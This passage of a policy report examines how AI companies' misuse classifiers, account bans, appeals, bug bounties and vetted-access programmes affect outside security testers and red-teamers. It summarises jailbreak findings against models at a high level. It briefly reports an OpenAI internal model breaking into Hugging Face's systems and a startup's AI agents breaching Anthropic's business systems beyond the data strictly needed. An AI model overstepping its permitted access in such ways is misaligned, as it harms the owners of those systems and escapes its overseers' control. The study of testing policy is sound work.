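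Giving up because of blocks is also not necessarily a chilling effect. A security researcher who stops after ten fallbacks may only have learned that Fable 5 won't help. Fear would play a part if the researcher thought each fallback might count against the account. Anthropic says the notice in its apps tells users which model answered, but does not say that the notice explains whether the flag could lead to a warning or a ban.

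There is some evidence that some people responded to the blocks by looking for another model instead of abandoning their work. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His account is second-hand, his business benefits when customers use several models, and he was describing customers in general, not testers.

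Usage records from June would not show whether the hidden safeguard deterred testers. Anthropic began replacing the safeguard within two days, and on 12 June took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks because of US export controls. Testers could not have used the model during those weeks even if they had wanted to.

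## OpenAI's account deactivations for "cyber abuse"

Users whom OpenAI penalises for "cyber abuse" can lose their whole account, including old conversations and prepaid credit, whereas users whose requests to Claude Fable 5 are flagged usually lose one answer from the model they chose. In October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who had been studying his own television, then restored it eleven days later and apologised.

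### The Samsung television case

The researcher, known on X as @log4j, used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to reverse-engineer the software of his 2025 Samsung television, working out what it does without the source code. He published his findings around 21 October. Borja (2026), in *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, reported his claims that the televisions record audio and take screenshots to target advertising, track which adverts people skip, and use connected soundbars as microphones.

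The fullest timeline is in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On 23 October @log4j wrote that OpenAI had deactivated his account for breaking its rules on "Cyber Abuse". He said he had lost about $500 in credit and some saved usage resets.

Three days later Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, responded to criticism from Eric S. Raymond, a veteran open-source programmer. Gogineni wrote that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming (Koebler, 2026, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*). On 3 November @log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI said it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologised and restored the account.

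The email and Gogineni's post support his main complaint, that the closure was a mistake. He is the only source for the $500 figure and for his claims that he never used OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities or write exploits and that he worked only on his own device. If OpenAI returned the credit along with the account, he lost eleven days of access but no money.

It is also unclear what triggered the closure. 凤凰网 suggests that his findings had attracted too much attention, but its only evidence is that OpenAI acted two days after he published them. A classifier could have flagged his conversations without anyone at OpenAI knowing about his post. The chilling effect depends partly on which explanation other researchers believe. Those who blame the conversations may do the same work with another company's model and still publish, while those who think OpenAI punished him for publishing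 may withhold their own findings, even if they are wrong about the reason.

Gogineni's remarks are not official permission for any reverse engineering that isn't malicious, although the same article treats them that way. An engineer's posts are not a policy, "mostly accidental" leaves room for some deliberate blocks, and OpenAI's email reportedly included nothing about reverse engineering or a change in the rules. OpenAI's written policy defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, and it covers dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. A television's owner has a good claim to be authorised to study it, though Samsung, which makes the software, may disagree.

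OpenAI had supported similar research six months earlier. In *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV*, Phan (2026) thanks the company for partnering on the project. OpenAI evidently did not object to the subject, at least when it knew who was doing the work.

### Other reports, and a fault in June

In April 2025, OpenAI closed a well-known jailbreak tester's account and restored it a day later. Koebler reports that other people who asked Codex to reverse-engineer hardware or their own code have received warnings or lost some access.

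In *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a doctoral student who studies language model security and sycophancy (models telling users what they want to hear) described losing an account over a "Cyber Abuse" flag. Some hours later, OpenAI's trust and safety team wrote that it had "incorrectly issued a warning", but the account stayed locked, along with more than two years of conversations and some prepaid credit. The student blamed an automated "final decision" that the human reviewer's message had not cancelled.

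In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe, a cybersecurity recruiter, reported losing an account after pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to sort them. The CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done that work for clients. OpenAI rejected the recruiter's appeal and said it would consider no further appeals. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 got only a warning, after what the user described as normal work on web pages.

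These reports are one-sided, and someone who had misused ChatGPT might tell a similar story. The student's report is the strongest because it quotes a retraction from OpenAI. The recruiter could only guess that the CVs caused the deactivation. Support staff answered both and moved the discussions to private tickets, so the outcomes aren't public. Like the complaints about Fable 5, the posts can't show how common such mistakes are.

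The suspensions of 5 June 2026 were a separate problem. A technical issue led OpenAI to suspend some accounts incorrectly, according to the company's status log, copied in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). OpenAI restored access and closed the incident after 2 hours and 42 minutes. The episode is not evidence of how well the company's classifiers distinguish researchers from attackers.

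Some complaints from that day are hard to classify. A user in the forum thread *Account Deactivated* received a ban email on 5 June, appealed, got an automated rejection and was still locked out when they posted. OpenAI's repair may have missed this account, or the company may have banned it for another reason. A support agent suggested appealing again but could not say how long a review would take. Users who hear such stories may not distinguish a technical fault from a classifier's mistake, and either can raise q, their perceived risk of a ban.

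### What a user learns from an appeal

OpenAI's deactivation emails give a reason and a link for requesting a review, and users who can't find the email can fill in a form instead. OpenAI asks for the user's account details and an explanation of why the deactivation was a mistake. It warns that a review may not restore the account, but promises to reverse the deactivation if the appeal succeeds.

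In the cases described here, OpenAI gave "cyber abuse" as the reason but did not identify the request that caused the flag, so an innocent user has to guess what to explain. When horiyuko157 asked for details, a support agent answered that some development work can resemble cyber misuse and mentioned the user's web-page editor as "one possibility". Withholding details is reasonable because they would also help attackers reword their requests. But a researcher who wins an appeal without learning what caused the flag may avoid everything similar in future.

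OpenAI doesn't always restore access after deciding in a user's favour, either. Like the doctoral student, a user in another thread, *Account Deactivated*, reported that OpenAI had admitted the mistake and promised to restore the account but had not done so.

Outsiders cannot easily check how often appeals to OpenAI succeed. The company's *Trust & transparency* page lists government data requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no totals for account closures or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate tables for the European Union, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, these count warnings as suspensions of service, so the suspension figures overstate how many users lost access.

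Anthropic does publish totals for bans and appeals. The table covers the half-year already discussed and two later ones. The ban total for late 2025 comes from an earlier Anthropic update, and the appeal figures for that period come from No AI Lockout, a campaign that quotes the company's data.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
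| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. The totals include bans for every reason, so they cannot show what happened to security researchers.

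Appeals to other online platforms succeed more often. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that platforms in the European Union reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them. The comparison is loose because many of those decisions concerned single posts, which are easier to judge than months of conversations.

Reliable appeals would weaken deterrence by lowering L, the loss a tester expects from a ban. Suppose a permanent ban costs a freelancer $20,000 and an eleven-day ban costs $600. If the company restores only 10% of wrongly closed accounts, each after eleven days, the average loss is 0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 600, or $18,060. A tester with $500 to gain would then stop once the perceived risk of a ban reached about 2.8%. If the company restores 90%, the average loss is $2,540, and the same tester would continue until the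 perceived risk reached almost 20%.

OpenAI reopened @log4j's account after press coverage and complaints from well-known programmers, so the outcome may not reassure an unknown tester. No AI Lockout similarly argues that public pressure can get a company's attention without proving that its appeal system works.

### Why many closures can be wrong

In the earlier example of flagged conversations, mistaken flags outnumbered correct ones. Adding human review shows how many of those mistakes can end in closed accounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its classifier flags 95% of the abusive accounts and 0.1% of the others. Staff review every flagged account, recognise all the abusive ones and clear 95% of the innocent ones.

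| Stage | Abusive accounts | Innocent accounts | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 99.99% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,500 | 99,990 | 91% |
| Closed after human review | 9,500 | about 5,000 | 34% |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in a thousand innocent accounts, yet about 91% of the accounts it flags are innocent. Reviewers correct most of these mistakes, but about a third of the account closures are still wrong.

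The result depends heavily on how rare abuse is, and also on how accurate the reviewers are. With 100,000 abusive accounts instead of 10,000, about 5% of closures would be wrong. With 10,000, the wrongful share falls to about 10% if reviewers clear 99% of the innocent accounts they review, and rises to about two thirds if they clear 80%. Real reviewers would also miss some abuse, especially after seeing ten false alarms for every real case. The example therefore can't be used to estimate what share of OpenAI's closures are mistakes.

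### Why security researchers run a higher risk

In this example, an average innocent user has a one in 20,000 chance of losing their account. Security researchers face a higher risk because their requests resemble an attacker's. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, which introduces vetted access for security work, gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of such a request. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions have caused friction for good-faith work and that its automated monitoring may affect security professionals.

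Researchers also make many such requests. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that it may temporarily revoke access to some models when an organisation's suspicious cybersecurity activity exceeds set thresholds. A full-time malware analyst could cross a threshold in a morning that someone asking a single question about malware probably wouldn't reach. Researchers may face milder measures first. According to *Guardian false positive crisis* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, Codex's classifier can send a risky request to an older model with weaker hacking skills or suppress the answer.

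Human review may help researchers less than other users, because a reviewer is no better able than a classifier to check who owns a television or whether a client has agreed to a test.

Suppose 100,000 of the innocent accounts belong to security researchers, the classifier flags 5% of them instead of 0.1%, and reviewers clear only 80% of those flags. The company then closes 1,000 of these accounts, or 1%, which is 200 times the average risk. Someone who would lose $20,000 with the account has an expected loss of $200, compared with $1 at the average risk.

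Red-teamers who test the AI model itself risk breaking OpenAI's rules, because a late-2025 version of its *Usage policies* prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI could treat the closure of @log4j's account as an error because, according to Gogineni, reverse engineering was never against the rules. But better classifiers and more careful reviewers would not protect a jailbreak tester unless OpenAI also made an exception for good-faith research.

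### Moving to models on the user's own computer

People who use AI for reverse engineering told Koebler that they were moving away from the big companies' models. Koebler expects this work to continue mainly on open-weight models that people run on their own computers, where no company can close an account. This is evidence that some users are moving away, but it doesn't establish how many. Some people in the article had run into refusals from Claude, so fear of losing an account was not their only reason to leave.

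After one of OpenAI's internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, according to 凤凰网. The models' safeguards misclassified the examination of attack logs and exploit code as an attack, and many requests failed. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to decode encrypted files and reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions. This also kept the attack data and passwords inside the company, which might have been reason enough to use a local model. Hugging Face moved the work to another model because of refusals, not fear of a ban.

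Not everyone can switch so easily, because running a capable model locally takes suitable hardware and some technical skill. Koebler worries that the people who could benefit most will lose out. After a deactivation, a professional may need only a few days to set up a replacement, but an amateur who wanted to revive one abandoned gadget may give up.

The effect of a tester leaving OpenAI depends on what they were testing. If a television researcher switches to a local model, the public can still learn what the television records. The doctoral student can also continue research on sycophancy after switching, but tests of GLM-5.2 cannot establish whether ChatGPT has the same flaw. In both cases, OpenAI loses subscription income and examples of legitimate security work that could help it correct its classifiers.

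The company's error statistics might even improve as researchers leave. Suppose half of the innocent people whom the classifier would have flagged in the base-rate example leave first. The innocent share of flagged accounts then falls from 91% to 84%, and a company that looked only at this figure could wrongly conclude that its classifier had improved.

### What enforcement achieves

OpenAI's large-scale monitoring for cyber abuse also catches real attackers. The company's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a developer who built malware by asking ChatGPT for one feature after another. The malware, which OpenAI calls ScopeCreep, stole passwords and tried to avoid security software. The developer also tried to avoid detection, but the monitoring found the activity. Judging an account by its whole pattern of requests may help catch such people, but it can also make a legitimate researcher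 look suspicious.

OpenAI also bans accounts for activity other than hacking. In August 2026, it banned Russian accounts that had run an influence operation across major social networks while using VPNs, which hide a user's location, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026).

It is harder to tell how much harm each closure prevents. In a case involving Russian-speaking malware developers, OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared technical clues with other companies. It found no evidence that its models had given the group abilities unavailable from public sources, and the models had refused direct requests for exploits and keyloggers. The closures may still have slowed the group down, and the shared clues may have helped others detect it. But attackers can move to local models as easily as researchers can, and no company monitors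 what they do there.

The base-rate example allows a rough comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a wrongful closure costs the average user $500, since most people don't depend on their account for work. The 5,000 wrongful closures then cost $2.5 million, and enforcement pays off if each of the 9,500 correct ones prevents more than about $260 of harm. Suppose news of the closures also leads 1,000 testers to drop one test each, worth $10,500 to the tester and everyone else combined, as in the earlier example. That adds $10.5 million, so each correct closure must now prevent about $1,370 of harm. A single successful extortion could cost far more than that, so enforcement may well be worthwhile even with this many mistakes. But about four fifths of the cost in this example comes from tests that never happen, which counts of bans and appeals don't include.

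## Bug bounties and vetted access as company-run routes for outside testers

Researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June 2026, three days after the release, placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

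AI companies want to learn of such findings before attackers do, so they run bug bounties for outsiders. They also offer some professionals vetted access to less restricted models. Both routes can make testing safer for people who qualify, on terms the companies set.

### What followed the Amazon report

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

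The company had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, though Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence with it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also produces more false positives in ordinary programming. It is therefore unclear whether officials came to see the finding as minor or were satisfied with the fix. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that organisations running and defending critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

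A future reporter can take some encouragement from this. Anthropic fixed the problem in less than three weeks, and none of the accounts described here mentions a penalty for the Amazon researchers. Amazon helped review the evidence and then draft a standard for judging similar findings. But Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, and an independent tester would not have Amazon's standing or lawyers.

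The size of the consequences, however, could discourage testers from reporting what they find. Someone who finds a borderline bypass could hardly expect the model to become unavailable worldwide, or to block honest programmers more often after it returned. A tester with no fear of a ban might still keep quiet to spare other users or avoid their anger, and a promise to protect the tester's account would not address that worry. The episode could also encourage reports from someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to be on sale and now knows that one report can remove it.

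Anthropic doesn't explain in its account how the government learned of the report. The company has since promised to notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to share the new safeguards with them for testing. Anyone who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic can therefore expect the US government to hear about it.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

In June, developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft it published in July rates jailbreaks for hacking on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The rating combines four scores, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

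| Criterion | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts, with severe consequences if misused | Existing tools, including other AI models, can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries |
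| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level, which they can later raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The Amazon finding would probably have received CJS-0, if Anthropic's tests of the weaker models were sound. A government that used the scale might then have left Fable 5 online, although the draft is not binding.

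Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. Testers therefore cannot rate their own findings without knowing what rival models can do. Checking this may require accounts with several companies, each with its own rules about such tests.

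A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work and stays confidential scores zero on discoverability, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online. This is a reasonable measure of danger, since attackers can read the post too. But it means that a tester who publishes may raise the finding's official severity, and testers have known since June how strongly a government can react. The draft also doesn't specify who counts as a "trusted" reporter.

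The scale covers only cybersecurity, so a chatbot that invents a medicine dose or encourages a delusion gets no rating, however many people it affects.

### What the bounties cover

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was then expanding an invitation-only programme with the bug bounty company HackerOne. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as chemical and biological weapons, and gave participants access to unreleased safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar round in 2025, again for classifiers not yet in public use.

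These programmes can attract a lot of testing for little money. Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge drew more than 300,000 chat interactions, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, an average of about $160 for each of the 339 participants, or 18 cents per interaction. Most participants earned nothing, so many of them must have taken part for other reasons, such as curiosity or reputation. They also had permission to attack the system, which ordinary users lack.

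Under rules published on 7 May 2026, Anthropic's general bug bounty pays for flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which people can report by email instead. The HackerOne programme that Anthropic launched after the Amazon report partly fills this gap, but it covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. In its announcements of that programme, Anthropic mentions neither payment nor protection for the tester's account.

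Google made a similar distinction when it launched a bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. It offered money for attacks such as stealing a user's data through an AI product, but asked people to report jailbreaks and harmful answers through the product's feedback tools. OpenAI has paid for jailbreaks, but its 2025 bounty for biology jailbreaks in ChatGPT's agent was open only to people the company had invited or approved. A non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

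### What a bounty hunter may do and publish

The May rules for Anthropic's general bounty exclude anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions. Testers must register their accounts with a special HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to their requests. This lets Anthropic distinguish registered testers from unknown attackers, which could prevent mistaken bans, but the rules don't guarantee that classifiers or reviewers will treat registered testers differently. These identifiers also prevent anonymous testing.

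Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, but it asks them not to tell anyone else that a flaw even exists until they have its written confirmation. It promises to acknowledge a report within three working days and to finish its investigation promptly, but it sets no deadline for the confirmation. Researchers remain free to report a similar flaw to other companies, since one weakness may affect several products.

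In return, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the rules, and it alone decides whether the research qualifies. HackerOne's standard safe-harbour text covered Anthropic's older disclosure programme, which has since closed. The May promise doesn't mention suspending or closing accounts. It also applies to research into "vulnerabilities", and the programme excludes jailbreaks, so jailbreak testers can't be sure they are protected even from legal action.

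Before handing over a finding, a cautious tester might ask Anthropic to promise that their account will stay open. That is risky, because a report must be unconditional to qualify for the safe harbour. OpenAI likewise requires people who report a security incident to share the information "unconditionally". These conditions protect companies from extortion, but they also leave honest reporters without leverage to get such assurances.

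### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) that Cathedral claimed the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the bug bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

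The rules as they stood in May could easily lead to such a disagreement. Testers may exploit a flaw only as far as is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, and they must avoid looking at data that the flaw exposes. But a company may dismiss a report that shows only that the tester got in. Suppose a tester gets into a system and sees the names of ten folders, one of them labelled "salaries". Seeing the names is enough to prove access. Opening the folder would prove that the access is serious, but it may break the company's rules even if other researchers consider it normal.

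AI agents make the limit harder to keep. A person who reaches a salary folder can stop and think, while an agent told to find the most damaging route may already have opened a file. The tester is responsible for the agent but may learn what it did only from the logs.

Both sides also had an interest in their version of events. A startup that sells security gains attention from a dramatic breach, and Anthropic gains if customers see the breach as small and caused by a rule-breaker. Bounty rules cannot settle such a dispute neutrally when the tested company has "final and sole discretion" over whether the tester acted in good faith.

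Cathedral attacked Anthropic's business systems rather than Claude, but jailbreak testers face a similar choice about how much evidence to collect. To show that a bypass is serious, they may need the model to produce something harmful. If they get it to answer one request it would normally refuse, the company may think the result is trivial, but it may treat 50 such answers as misuse. A company could reduce this uncertainty by stating how many outputs a tester may collect and how harmful they may be.

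### What Anthropic checks before loosening its safeguards

Vetted access serves people whose own work triggers the safeguards. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers security professionals three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
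| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals applying for Defense Access need a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a description of their security work. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their business registration number and confirm that they protect their accounts properly. For Red Team Access, organisations must also carry out background checks and show a record in the field, such as a certified security programme or credit for a publicly listed vulnerability.

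These checks establish who is asking but are much less useful for finding out whether the system's owner has permitted a particular test. In-house red teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, so Anthropic still relies on their word. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still be blocked by mistake, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

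The equivalent for biologists is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Fable 5 still didn't answer their professional questions in August 2026. The program gives them access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and leaves all the other safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that the first participants had joined, in partnership with the US government, and that Anthropic planned to admit more scientists. The announcement doesn't describe what Anthropic checks. At that time only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a biologist in Brazil could not get access, whatever their record.

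The cybersecurity programme opened up faster. It didn't include Mythos models in September, but by December verified individuals could use Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access. This suggests that some early exclusions were temporary.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity works in a similar way. Individuals can verify their identity to get fewer interruptions in defensive work, and companies can request access for a whole team. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic's programme after joining OpenAI's. Verification with one company doesn't carry over to another, so a tester who wants to compare different companies' models has to apply to each.

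OpenAI's route for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower. It is limited to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work. A scientist who is between jobs, or whose university has no such agreement, faces the same friction but cannot apply.

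### Who is left out

The largest gap is that Anthropic's cybersecurity programme lets people use Claude to test other systems, but nothing in its description permits them to attack Claude's own safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy also continues to apply in full. A verified malware analyst may therefore have less to fear when analysing malware, but no more protection than anyone else when looking for jailbreaks. The programme also doesn't adjust the safeguards on Fable 5.2, the model most people can use.

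Independent security testers can get only part of the access they need. Bug bounty hunters qualify for Defense Access, which covers checking a vulnerability but not developing offensive tools. Red Team Access is open only to organisations. Without a recognised accreditation, membership or recent vulnerability credit, a small testing firm must be at least a year old and have at least two certified testers, which excludes a freelancer who has just set up a company. Work for clients needs further approval, even at the lowest access level.

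Journalists fit the categories poorly. A reporter testing whether a chatbot helps stalkers has no security job to describe and may not want the company to know about the story in advance. People who use the free version of Claude or are unwilling to show identity documents cannot apply.

An organisation's country can also affect whether it gets access, though applicants may find it hard to tell how much. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for turning organisations down, including their legal environment and the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. It also said Anthropic would take a "more cautious approach" to those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The December version omits this list, so an applicant in a country with strong state control over companies cannot tell whether it still applies.

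### How vetting changes the risk of a ban

Verification should lower q, the perceived risk of losing an account, because a reviewer who knows the user is a malware analyst has less reason to suspect them. It may also raise L, the loss, because someone whose passport Anthropic has checked would find it harder to start again with a new account. Suppose, using invented figures, that verification cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2% but doubles the loss from $20,000 to $40,000. The expected loss still falls, from $200 to $80. Most professionals would be better off verified, unless they fear being identified. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data unless they are organisations with an exemption, so the programme offers little to an individual who objects to being watched.

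Vetted access could leave people who remain unverified worse off. Suppose 10,000 accounts ask for help with exploits, and 1,000 of them belong to attackers. An account chosen at random has a 10% chance of belonging to an attacker. If 8,000 of the 9,000 honest users get verified and no attackers do, that chance rises to 50% among the remaining unverified accounts. The same request from an unverified user now looks much more suspicious, even though the user's behavior hasn't changed. The company could limit the damage by blocking such requests without closing accounts. But if it closes accounts more readily, vetted access will increase the deterrent effect on people who cannot join.

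### How much testing depends on consent

Much outside testing continues. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two organisations to test its cybersecurity safeguards, alongside automated testing by the security startup Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It has also promised US government partners earlier access to its most capable models and staff to help with the tests. All of this testing requires Anthropic's agreement, and Anthropic chooses which organisations to hire.

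Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products that anyone can use. A tester with an ordinary account needs no special contract but depends on the company to leave the account open. Developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and whether the results are published. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they are well placed to know how such arrangements work, but they would also benefit from the expansion of auditing that they recommend.

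Needing a company's consent influences what outside testers study, even when the company never censors a result. Anthropic's jailbreak bounties focus on weapons and hacking, where a single failure could do great harm, and testers who want payment or permission will tend to work on those subjects. None of the bounties described here would have paid for a finding about sycophancy, the subject studied by the doctoral student whose account OpenAI locked over a "Cyber Abuse" flag.

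## The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour and what came of it

Bug bounties and vetted access protect people a company has admitted, for work it wants done. A group of 23 researchers asked AI companies in March 2024 to protect uninvited testers too, including those whose findings might embarrass the companies. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), proposed two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, meaning tests that aim to improve safety and avoid doing harm. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend or close accounts over such research.

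### Suspensions at four companies

According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (which ran the chatbot Pi) and Midjourney (which sells an image generator) had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. They report that Midjourney did so most often. The paper gives no totals and few details because the affected researchers wanted to stay anonymous.

The proposal describes only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors. Southen and Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, and such losses quickly add up to hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account was also difficult because the company blocked credit cards and email addresses.

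Midjourney then changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action. The company wrote that if a user's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues present Southen's suspensions as a result of the evaluation. Midjourney gave no reasons, so it may have been reacting to the criticism or to prompts that produced copyrighted images.

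### How strong the evidence is

The paper's other evidence of a chilling effect comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers wait to see how a company treats someone else's study before starting their own. Some test text prompts instead of images, which would be more provocative, and some share sensitive findings only with close contacts. In a talk about the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, one of the authors added that testers may worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies.

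These accounts are specific and plausible, but nobody counted how many people held back or how many projects they dropped. That makes them weaker evidence than the surveys of security researchers, which give figures. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they heard only from people who had chosen to do safety research, not from anyone the risk had deterred entirely. This would understate the effect, but people with a grievance were probably more likely to join a campaign for new rules, which would overstate it.

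Most of the outside research that the authors knew of tested OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 has open weights, so its popularity may be a sign that fear of suspension pushed researchers away from closed models. That fear makes OpenAI's popularity harder to explain, since the company had suspended researchers. But its models were powerful and widely used, and the authors write that it often enforced its rules laxly.

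Plenty of testing went ahead. Longpre and colleagues cite about 20 studies of jailbreaks and similar flaws in released models, several by people who also signed the proposal. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to the US Congress, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) respond that laboratories with direct connections to the companies do much of this work, while thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. This is reasonable, but they give no figures to support it. The evidence shows that companies could punish good-faith testers and sometimes did, but not how many tests never took place.

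### Seven companies' rules in 2024

Longpre and colleagues also compared the published policies of seven developers. All seven had acceptable use rules, but none offered a full legal safe harbour for research beyond security.

| Company | Legal protection for outside testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for individual decisions | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
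| OpenAI | Security research and some research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | None explicit, but it allows adversarial tests if the tester reports harmful outputs | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | In part | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

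OpenAI had added model safety to its safe harbour in late January 2024, after seeing an early draft of the proposal. The addition covered "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", so it was unclear whether someone outside a university could test a model for dangerous advice. The authors emailed OpenAI to ask about exemptions from its usage policy but got no reply.

A "yes" in the table does not guarantee that a process works. Midjourney is listed as having an appeals process, yet the same paper cites Southen's experience as an example of suspension without an opportunity to appeal. Midjourney may have introduced appeals after that suspension, or the process may not have helped in practice.

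### The two promises

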